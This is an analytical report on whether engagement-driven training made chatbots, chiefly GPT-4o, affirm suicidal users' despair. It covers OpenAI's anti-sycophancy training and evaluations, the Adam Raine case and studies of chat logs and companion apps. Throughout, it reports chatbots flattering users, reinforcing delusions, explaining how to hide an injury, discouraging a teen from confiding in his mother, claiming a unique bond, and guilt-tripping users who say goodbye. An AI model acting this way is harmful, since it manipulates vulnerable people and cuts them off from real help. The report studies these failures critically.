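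The effect of conversation length is harder to isolate. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, found that chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted replies to clear mental health prompts in brief exchanges. In longer conversations, designed to resemble teenagers' real ones, their performance "degraded dramatically," according to the report quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. The testers also found that chatbots missed warning signs that were less explicit. The longer conversations were more realistic and probably subtler than the short ones, so length alone may not explain the decline.

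The study with Lee has the same limitation, since his delusion was more developed after 116 turns than after 50. A long conversation about cooking, followed by the same test messages, would have separated the effect of length from the effect of content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried something similar with science and mathematics and found that length alone slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so the content of Lee's conversation is the more likely reason for GPT-4o's decline. GPT-5.2's improvement shows that content doesn't affect every model in the same way.

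Researchers have studied user persistence less directly in conversations about suicide. Yao and colleagues showed that trained models often abandon correct answers when a user merely objects, but they used multiple-choice questions. Transluce repeated its conversations with the same user profiles, which allows close comparisons between models. Testing the effect of persistence would require users who are identical except that some accept the first suggestion of help and others refuse it five times.

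### What a difference between models leaves open

Besides engagement incentives, companies' models differ in size, age, pre-training data and safety training. The chatbots built on them also differ in their system prompts and in the filters that check messages for danger. Any of these differences could make one chatbot safer than another with the same user.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) illustrates how much a chatbot's replies can change without any change to its reward signals. Its simulated users include a former teacher with a spiritual delusion who wants to take her mother out of a medical facility against medical advice. In one condition, the system had to assess the user's beliefs before each reply, and by turn 13 it had correctly identified the delusion 12 times. The paper presents the resulting conversation as an example of how recognizing a delusion makes a safe reply possible. The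 comparison is imperfect because the conversations with and without this step had diverged somewhat by then.

Researchers can exclude some of these differences by testing models through an API, the direct connection that software developers use. Nicholls and colleagues did this without adding a system prompt, so the standing instructions in consumer apps can't explain their results. The remaining differences probably come mostly from training. However, ordinary users talk to the app, so the results may not reflect the responses they get.

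Studies disagree about how much it matters whether a model is tested through its app or its API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the ChatGPT app and the API. The language model Kimi K2 played the user in 20-turn conversations from 14 starting points, and two people graded every turn. In the app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, though it still misbehaved substantially. Transluce, which had special access from three developers, found that apps were generally no safer than the API apart from their banners with crisis resources. Both findings could be right if the app makes some behaviors better and others worse, or if the difference has shrunk in newer models. Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the API because OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT.

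Even a difference that comes entirely from training needn't come from training for engagement. The safer models show signs of deliberate safety work. Anthropic measured encouragement of delusions when it developed Claude Opus 4.5, and Nicholls and colleagues thought GPT-5.2's repetition of certain phrases and metaphors suggested that OpenAI had trained it for such conversations. This kind of training can suppress a harmful behavior whatever its cause, so its success doesn't reveal that cause. The comparisons show that developers could have prevented many of these replies, which matters for judging their responsibility, but not that the developers of the worse models had rewarded approval or retention.

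xAI may have rewarded Grok for answers that users enjoyed, or it may have done little safety training, since it promotes Grok as uncensored. Grok's scores would probably look similar in either case, and there is no public list of the reward signals that would show which explanation is right.

To isolate the effect of engagement-optimized training, the table would have to compare two versions of one model whose training differed only in the weight given to users' approval. Meta's experiment with hearts produced almost exactly two such versions, but Han and colleagues did not report how each responded to the same despairing user over a long conversation.

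## What happened when OpenAI trained against sycophancy

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. Since then it has kept changing how ChatGPT handles distressed users and has published some of the results. This was a badly controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed many things at once and evaluated the results itself. But some of the figures come from real conversations, which outside researchers can't collect on that scale.

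### Rewarding the model for agreeing less

After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI tried to make the restored GPT-4o less sycophantic with a new system prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's output less than training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore changed the training. It used conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. The card doesn't say who or what did the scoring, or how much weight the score had.

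Such a score works as a penalty in a weighted sum of rewards. In the first section's invented example, a flattering answer beat a frank one by 0.70 to 0.65 once user approval had half the weight. Subtracting 0.1 from the flattering answer's total would reverse that result without any change to the weight on approval.

OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that could provoke a sycophantic reply, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145. GPT-5's fast model, which answers most questions, scored 0.052, 64 percent lower, and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

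The A/B result is the more persuasive of the two. OpenAI assigned users to models at random, so differences in what people wrote can't easily explain a gap that large. The test also compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, which was probably much the same model Adam Raine used in his last two weeks.

These results call for caution, partly because OpenAI gives only the relative fall in sycophantic replies in live use. They might have gone from 30 in 100 to 9, or from 1 in 100 to 0.3. OpenAI also trained the model on a sycophancy score and then reported an improvement in sycophancy scores. If the score mostly measured compliments, the model would have learned to stop complimenting users but could still have accepted whatever they believed, as some models did with the deluded user in the study by Nicholls and colleagues.

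General sycophancy may have been only part of the problem. In late August 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o. If those replies had come only from a general habit of agreeing, they should have fallen by about the same roughly 70 percent as sycophancy did. The comparison is rough, since a reply can be non-ideal because it omits a hotline, even if it doesn't agree with anything. Still, it counts somewhat against the idea that one habit, learned from harmless chats, accounts for most of what went wrong in mental health emergencies.

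### The October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 again, this time with distressed users in mind. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped. Some wrote ideal responses for the model to learn from, and some rated its replies.

The same post gives the company's first estimate of how many suicidal people use ChatGPT. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this is 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the number would now be at least 1.5 million if the share hasn't changed.

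These are estimates of something rare, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change them a lot. For example, if 1,500 people in a million are at risk, a detector that finds 1,350 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest would flag about 2,350 people, over 50 percent more than the true number. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder put the number affected at about three million a week, roughly the sum of these two groups and the emotionally attached users, but that sum counts some people more than once.

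OpenAI judged replies against written guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe good and bad behavior in sensitive conversations. It used automated graders to compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August version, estimated the change in live use, and had clinicians compare the October version with GPT-4o.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance | Psychosis, mania and similar |
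|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that complied, August GPT-5 | 77% | 50% | 27% |
| Replies that complied, October GPT-5 | 91% | 97% | 92% |
| Resulting fall in failures | 61% | 94% | 89% |
| Estimated fall in live use | 65% | about 80% | 65% |
| Fall from GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 52% | 42% | 39% |

The third row is calculated from the two above it. The automated graders and the clinicians found fairly similar improvements on suicide, but the clinicians found much smaller improvements on emotional reliance and psychosis. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August GPT-5, but that should have made the improvement look larger, unless the August GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o.

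The way OpenAI built the tests probably explains part of the gap. OpenAI says in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it built the new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each failed on a different 10 percent of conversations, a test made up entirely of the first model's failures would give it 0 percent and the other about 90 percent. The October model is surely better than the August one, but a test like this exaggerates the improvement.

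The addendum also reports separate results for two kinds of conversation about self-harm. When users expressed an intent to harm themselves, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules fell from 12.6 to 6.7 percent. When users asked for instructions, it fell from 19.5 to 11.0 percent. Both drops are a little under half, compared with a 61 percent drop in the blog post, perhaps because the addendum counts only forbidden content and the post also counts replies that are merely poor. OpenAI doesn't separately report how often the model affirms despair, and the result for intent is its closest measure of that.

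Even the clinicians' ratings are a rough standard. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, while two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50 percent of the time. Platformer, a technology newsletter, took the disagreement as a sign that professionals have no consensus on what makes a good reply to someone in crisis. A reward signal based on their ratings has the same uncertainty, but it has a clear advantage over a thumbs-up because a clinician can mark down a reply that the user would have liked.

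### Newer figures and a new test

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported newer results from OpenAI. According to Digital Trends, the company's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99 percent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model, which Digital Trends doesn't name.

The figure appears to be a share of replies, not conversations. OpenAI scores simulated conversations this way in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, counting every message the chatbot sends, whereas its older tests counted only the last. If each reply independently had a 1 percent chance of breaking the rules, a conversation with 50 replies would have about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one bad reply. Bad replies tend to cluster, so the true share of conversations is probably much lower. But at 86 percent per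 reply, nearly every long conversation would have contained a bad reply unless the failures clustered heavily.

Some of the progress since 2025 came from changing the model's input. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which carry relevant warning signs from earlier in a conversation, or from previous ones, into the current exchange. With them, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent. Across separate conversations, the gain was 39 percent with GPT-5.5 Instant. If the 50 percent is a relative increase, the model previously responded safely at most two thirds of the time, so the test must have been hard.

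In September 2026, OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, a test that others can use. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and neglected ordinary conversations about stress or a difficult relationship. The benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which just over half are non-acute and 28 percent are emergencies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote scoring criteria and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance.

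This design is better than a single verdict of safe or unsafe because it can reward a model for asking a good question. But a total score can hide the behavior that matters here. A reply that earned 8 points for empathy and 6 for practical advice but lost 10 for agreeing that life was hopeless would still have a total of 4. Anyone using the benchmark to study whether models affirm despair would need to look at that criterion alone. OpenAI's results show that models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation is.

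### Why the improvement doesn't identify the cause

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, OpenAI changed nearly every part of ChatGPT that could affect its replies to a suicidal user.

| Change | When | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Different use of users' feedback | Between the rollback and August 2025 | Training, in ways not described |
| Reward signal against sycophancy | GPT-5, August 2025 | Training |
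| "Safe completions", which reward the most helpful answer within safety limits | GPT-5, August 2025 | Training |
| Reminders to take a break | August 2025 | The app |
| Distressed users sent to reasoning models | From September 2025 | Which model answers |
| Clinicians' example answers and ratings | October 2025 update | Training and testing |
| Wider access to crisis hotlines | By October 2025 | The app |
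| Parental controls and alerts | By November 2025 | Who else finds out |
| Safety summaries | By May 2026 | What the model reads |

In August 2025, OpenAI also said it was adjusting the filters that block dangerous replies. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company chose reasoning models for distressed users because they apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

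Parental controls can't improve a model's score on a fixed set of test messages, but filters and rerouting could well reduce bad replies in live use without any retraining. OpenAI credits the 65 percent fall in bad replies about self-harm in live use to both its additional safeguards and the improved model. Some of that fall may have come from OpenAI sending sensitive messages to a safer model when people had picked GPT-4o.

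The results do establish that training could change the behavior. The clearest evidence is the comparison of the August and October versions, because it used test conversations rather than whatever users wrote that month. Scores on suicide and self-harm rose by 14 percentage points in seven weeks. They should barely have changed if the strong version of the steering explanation were true.

None of this shows that approval signals caused the behavior. Suppose two models each affirm despair in 40 percent of conversations with hopeless users, one because it was trained on thumbs-up clicks and the other because it was pre-trained on gloomy text. If new training divides the odds of affirming despair by six, both rates drop to 10 percent, so nobody could tell the cause from the drop alone.

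To find the cause, OpenAI would have to change the approval signal alone. It may have changed that signal after the rollback, because in August 2025 it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback." That change has the most bearing on the engagement explanation, but OpenAI has said almost nothing about it.

OpenAI also kept users' preferences in the system. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model should answer each message, and OpenAI trains it continuously, partly on which responses users prefer. The router doesn't write replies, so this is a weaker influence than a reward signal on the chatbot itself. But the improvement happened while user approval still had a role, which fits the view that a strong enough counterweight matters more than removing approval altogether.

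### Who checked the results

OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the test conversations and published the scores. Its own models also did much of the grading, including GPT-5.6 Sol for MentalHealthBench. Diario TI treats that benchmark's scores as OpenAI's conclusions, not as independent clinical validation, and the company's other figures aren't independent validation either. The clinicians were only partly independent, because OpenAI recruited them and some may have rated a model trained on example answers they had written.

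Newer models have proved safer in most independent tests, including Transluce's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised GPT-5's advice for being specific to a user's symptoms but said the model couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. An MIT lab found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI's graders gave the October version 97 percent on that subject, but the MIT lab may have tested the earlier version.

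The harshest outside assessment was of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated it an "Unacceptable Risk," according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Researchers posing as teenagers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They set up more than a dozen fresh accounts and used them to talk about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, in some cases for as long as an hour, but the linked parent accounts received only a few alerts. Clinical reviewers thought much of the crisis advice was sound, but many conversations that should have led to a referral didn't.

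OpenAI called the testing flawed, saying most of it may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts, but it less easily explains the missing referrals, because the chatbot makes those in its replies. The institute isn't disinterested either, since part of its funding comes from industry and Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, the California law named after Adam Raine that will require such referrals and alerts from July 2027. The failures the newspaper describes are mostly omissions, so replies that affirm despair could be as rare as the 99 percent figure suggests even if missed referrals remain common.

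### What the safer model cost

Protests from users who felt they had lost a friend soon led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When Sam Altman took questions on a livestream in late October 2025, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. He said that some users really loved the model and that it was harming some users, and he promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

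OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, publicly citing dwindling use. In internal meetings, officials also said the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm, according to people briefed on the decision. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, most of them wanting the model kept.

The protesters were a small minority, but OpenAI's figure that 0.1 percent of all ChatGPT users used GPT-4o each day makes them look smaller than they were. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. If 5 percent of users were paying that much, 0.1 percent of all users would have been 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o.

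Users' loyalty to GPT-4o is some evidence that what made it risky also made it popular. People involved in its training told the Journal that colleagues credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. But GPT-5 was both less sycophantic and colder, so the protests don't show which change users objected to.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

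Two months earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that it didn't measure success "by time spent or clicks" and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. The daily-user target doesn't strictly contradict this, because someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who chats for hours. OpenAI had also been open about tracking return visits.

But a company can meet such a target without attracting anyone new. If 100 people who use ChatGPT an average of four days a week start using it 4.2 days a week, the average number of daily users rises from 57 to 60, or 5 percent. The target therefore gives the company a reason to make ChatGPT more of a daily habit, and the people who depend on it most already use it every day. There is no evidence that OpenAI weakened the training against sycophancy to meet the target, but the target shows that retention still mattered to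 the people running the product after the lawsuits began.

OpenAI released the safer update on 3 October. By the middle of the month, Altman had announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, but OpenAI didn't publish the figures behind that claim until 27 October. Those figures are for the default model, so they don't show whether ChatGPT does as well with a suicidal user who has picked the "friendly" personality. OpenAI could find out by running the same thousand test conversations with that setting on.

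## Whether chatbots discourage suicidal users from seeking outside help

A chatbot can stop agreeing that life is hopeless and still discourage a suicidal user from talking to anyone else. This behavior is useful for testing the engagement explanation because training for approval and selecting for retention should affect it differently.

A model trained on user approval can be expected to go along with whatever the user wants, including a wish to get help. It would encourage a suicidal boy to tell his mother if he wanted to, and agree that he needn't if he dreaded telling her. A model selected for retention would tend to encourage him to rely on it rather than on his mother, even without any prompting from him, as long as such replies bring people back.

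| The user's position | Reply expected from training on approval | Reply expected from selecting for retention |
|---|---|---|
| He wants to tell his mother | Encouragement | Doubts about telling her, or an offer to talk here instead |
| He doesn't want to tell her | Agreement | Agreement |
| He hasn't mentioned other people | No particular tendency | Hints that the chatbot understands him best |

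If a user doesn't want to tell his mother he is suicidal, both kinds of training lead to the same reply, so his chats can't show which one caused it. Safety training should push the model to recommend help whatever he says. His own words may also affect the reply, because a model that only matches the tone of a conversation may belittle his mother if he has been doing so for an hour.

### What Adam Raine had said about his brother and mother

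The best-known example is a March 2025 reply in which ChatGPT told Adam Raine that his brother had met only the version of himself that Raine let him see. Edelson PC's amended complaint introduces the reply by saying that Raine had described himself as close only to ChatGPT and his brother. By that account, ChatGPT was contradicting Raine's statement that he was close to his brother.

Raine's actual message, which PolitiFact published in December 2025 from transcript excerpts the family provided, gives a different impression. He called ChatGPT his only friend, added "Maybe my brother too," and then took that back, writing that his brother was friends with "what I show him" and that ChatGPT knew more about him than his brother did. Raine drew the contrast himself, and ChatGPT agreed. Training on approval could easily produce such a reply, and so could a model's habit of continuing in the user's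 tone.

ChatGPT itself added the claim that it had seen everything and was still there. Training for retention or rapport might explain this, but so might the fact that the user had just called it his only friend. The complaint quotes only 39 of the reply's 384 words. The rest might include advice to let his brother see more of him, or it might resemble the quoted part.

The exchanges about his mother are harder to interpret. On 24 March he asked whether anyone would notice an injury, and ChatGPT told him how to hide it. He then tried to get his mother to see the injury, and she said nothing. ChatGPT described her as "the one person who should be paying attention" and told him that he wasn't invisible to the chatbot. Here too, ChatGPT reinforced a disappointment he already felt.

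Three days later he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT replied that for now it was "okay—and honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. His parents say he was considering whether to confide in her, but the complaint paraphrases his side, so it isn't clear whether he wanted encouragement to confide in her or permission to stop trying.

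Minutes later, ChatGPT urged him not to leave a sign of his plans for someone to find, and offered their chat instead. This reply is the hardest to explain by training on approval, because he had just said he wanted someone to find the sign and stop him. Asking him to put it away could have been ordinary safety advice if ChatGPT had then referred him to a person. The complaint puts an ellipsis between the two halves of the reply, so the omitted text may have included such a referral. ChatGPT also offered to help him think about who "might be safest" to talk to in real life, and in the next sentence offered to keep it "just here, just us."

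Two of these four exchanges look like agreement, one is unclear, and one goes against what he said he wanted. This is too little evidence to show that selecting for retention was responsible, particularly since the family's lawyers chose the excerpts.

### How more than 100 referrals fit with these replies

OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals, reported by Carrier Management, combines referrals to crisis resources with referrals to trusted individuals. A chatbot could therefore reach that count by repeatedly giving a hotline number, even while advising a boy not to tell his mother.

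According to the Oman Observer, Matthew Raine saw helpline messages particularly when his son had asked for specific information. The replies the family objects to here came when his son was talking about people he knew. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who want to hurt themselves toward help. That training may have worked better on obviously dangerous requests than on a remark about a brother.

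Both sides could be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ChatGPT referred a user to outside help 100 times: 95 times when he asked for information and 5 times when he was thinking of confiding in someone. Suppose it also discouraged him from confiding in someone 20 times. OpenAI could truthfully report five referrals for every discouraging reply, even though ChatGPT discouraged him 20 of the 25 times he was thinking of confiding in someone.

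To find the real figures, coders would have to read the full transcripts and mark every exchange that touches on outside help. For each one, they would record who raised the subject, whether Raine wanted help, was unsure or had refused it, and whether ChatGPT encouraged him to seek it, discouraged him or did neither. They would also record whether the help was a hotline, a doctor or someone he knew. They would need to read several messages back each time, as the exchange about his brother shows.

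They would also have to record whether ChatGPT kept the conversation going after a referral. The Raines allege that it usually did, with lines such as "I'm here if you want to talk more." Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told PolitiFact that mentioning a hotline while continuing to chat "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement and overdependence." That criticism is fair for some replies but not all. A chatbot that keeps talking with a user while he texts his sister helps him reach her, but if it offers to talk so that he needn't text her, it discourages him from reaching her. A single code for "continued the conversation" would cover both cases.

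According to OpenAI, Raine told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. If he wrote this before the replies about his mother, ChatGPT may have been agreeing with him; if he wrote it afterwards, he may have been repeating a view of his family that ChatGPT had encouraged. The dates of the messages in the sealed transcripts could show which came first.

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT's advice was the only thing in the product that could have led Raine to another person. OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until that September, and it has said that it does not refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy. Outside the product, help depended on Raine telling someone or someone noticing.

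### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) did some similar coding on a much larger set of real conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Some answered a survey, others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit that supports such people, and journalists referred a few. The researchers kept only logs with signs of delusional thinking, so these were all serious cases. One of the 19 had died by suicide. Most of the chats whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o.

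The logs contain 391,562 messages. A Gemini model labeled them with 28 codes, and two of the researchers checked all 81 messages it labeled as suicidal and confirmed 69. Only three of the 19 people wrote more than four such messages, so the results on suicide depend heavily on a few users.

After these disclosures, the chatbot acknowledged the person's painful feelings in 66.2 percent of cases. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside resources in 56.4 percent, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. The percentages include a small statistical adjustment, and the underlying counts appear to be 47, 40 and 7.

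The chatbot therefore often validated feelings without referring the person to anyone, which fits the complaint's description of ChatGPT fairly well, although omitting a referral is different from arguing against one. The figure of seven is also uncertain. In a separate check of ten messages that the Gemini model had labeled as encouraging or facilitating self-harm, most of the human raters agreed with the label on only three. One of the doubtful messages was a mystical passage about resurrection. If the same error rate applied here, only about two of the seven labels would be correct, though labels on messages that directly follow a suicidal disclosure are probably more reliable.

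None of the 28 codes covers discouraging a user from seeking help. The closest is a claim of unique connection, in which the chatbot contrasts itself with other people, as in "I'm the only one who gets you." The Gemini model applied this code to 19,940 of the chatbots' messages, including at least five in each of 17 of the 19 logs. Human raters agreed with 7 of the 11 such labels they checked. At that rate, raters would agree with about 12,700 of the labels.

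ChatGPT's reply about Raine's brother would certainly have received this label, so it was not an isolated case. Such claims seem to have been routine in long, intimate conversations that ended badly, though nobody knows how common they are in ordinary ones. Different companies' models seem to have moved in this direction at about the same time. PolitiFact reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, audited 59 language models and found that expressions of intimacy toward users increased rapidly in mid-2024, when GPT-4o and some of its competitors came out. But a chatbot can claim to understand someone best without telling them to avoid their family, and chatbots made most of these claims to people who were not talking about suicide.

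In the logs, once a user had expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. In 16 of the logs, the user complained of isolation at least five times. Both facts suggest that the chatbot follows the user into an exclusive relationship, as one would expect if it were trained on user approval.

One log suggests the opposite. The user doubted the chatbot's claims and brought it articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A model that only agreed with its users would have accepted the doubts. The user may have hoped the chatbot would dismiss them, but this is still one of the clearer cases of a chatbot turning someone away from other people's advice.

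Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long as they otherwise did. They suggest that such tactics may lead to excessive use. But the pattern held for users' messages as well as chatbots', and people who declare their love to a chatbot probably talk to it longer regardless of how it replies.

Their logs are also a reason not to make too much of referral counts. Many participants had repeated crises while messaging, and the researchers conclude that phone numbers may not work for everyone. They suggest exploring whether crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation.

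### Replies to goodbyes

Goodbyes offer a cleaner test of whether chatbots resist a user's leaving, because someone who says goodbye clearly wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp (2025) studied goodbyes on companion apps, which offer artificial friends and partners. They had a GPT model play the user. It opened with a question or a casual comment, chatted naturally for a while and then said goodbye. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random for it to talk to.

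Two of the researchers read the replies to these farewells and judged whether they were emotionally manipulative. Coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. In one, the chatbot implies that the user is hurting it by leaving. In another, it asks questions that seem to demand an answer.

Training on approval doesn't easily explain why a chatbot would try to keep a user from leaving. An agreeable chatbot would have said goodbye, as Meta's did more often after training on users' heart reactions. The behavior is easier to explain if a company favors long sessions. Retention explains it less well, because a company that wants users to return the next day has no obvious reason to make leaving unpleasant.

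There are also innocent explanations for the clinging. Many companion characters are playing a part, and a character written as a needy lover will object to being left. Models trained on fiction may also imitate its many dramatic farewells. Without knowing how the companies trained the models behind these three apps, we can't say how much of the clinging came from training that rewarded engagement.

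The simulated users in these conversations were making small talk and had no reason to seek help. A suicidal person's goodbye may be a warning, and a chatbot that cheerfully let him go would be doing worse than one that tried to keep him talking. Leaving an app is also different from turning to another person. A chatbot might plead with a user to stay and still urge him to call his sister, or it might wish him good night after agreeing that she wouldn't understand.

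To test this behavior, researchers could give a model three simulated suicidal users: one who plans to tell his mother, one who refuses to, and one who hasn't mentioned anybody. They would then repeat the test with a version of the model that had been neither trained on approval nor selected for retention. If only the approval-trained version stopped recommending help when the user refused, approval would be the likely cause. If the version selected for retention also cast doubt on the plan to tell his mother, that would be good evidence against selecting for retention. Transluce's finding that newer models more often help users connect with other people shows that developers can change this behavior, but it doesn't show what caused the behavior in older models.

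### Whether chatbots take the place of other people

A chatbot can take up time a user would have spent with his family, even if it never criticizes them. Before Raine died, OpenAI warned in a report quoted by PolitiFact that users might form social relationships with the AI, "reducing their need for human interaction."

The largest effort to measure this was a four-week randomized trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

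People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and socialized less. This is only a correlation, even though the trial was randomized, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but participants decided how long to talk. The comparisons between voices and topics are stronger evidence. Both altered the outcomes, so a developer's choices can affect how people fare. A companion study by Phang and colleagues looked at emotional use of ChatGPT itself, but records of use also show only correlations.

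*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports contrasting evidence from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Three percent, or about 30 people, said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The students were lonelier than typical students, yet felt highly supported by other people. Many used the app as a friend, a therapist and an intellectual mirror at the same time.

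Those 30 reports should be taken seriously because the students know things about their own state of mind that chat logs don't contain. But the survey had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without a chatbot. It also couldn't include anyone who had died or had stopped using the app because it made things worse. The students' high level of support suggests that Replika hadn't replaced their friends, but the survey didn't measure their support before they began using it, so they may have had more then. A chatbot can also relieve a suicidal thought one night and still make the user less likely to tell anyone about it.

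Some experimental evidence suggests that chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long study in which participants felt less lonely after each day's session with a chatbot, and on most days they were less lonely afterwards than a control group. But loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, which the researchers attributed to the study's design, and they analyzed only the people who completed all seven days. Feeling less lonely might also give someone the confidence to call a friend, or it might remove their reason for calling.

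*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) was designed to fill the main gap in this research. The researchers randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play games without AI, and checked every day that they were doing so. Most earlier studies of three to five weeks had no control group, and the only one that did told people in that group to keep using AI and the internet as usual. The researchers also cite evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. If so, the week-long study of loneliness ended about when displacement might begin.

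The researchers expected the effects to vary from person to person. They hypothesized that the more someone longs for connection, the more human the chatbot seems to them and the more it affects their dealings with other people. A trial's average result can obscure such differences. If 5 volunteers in 100 cut their time with friends from ten hours a week to four and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 18 minutes, even though those five might be the volunteers most like Adam Raine.
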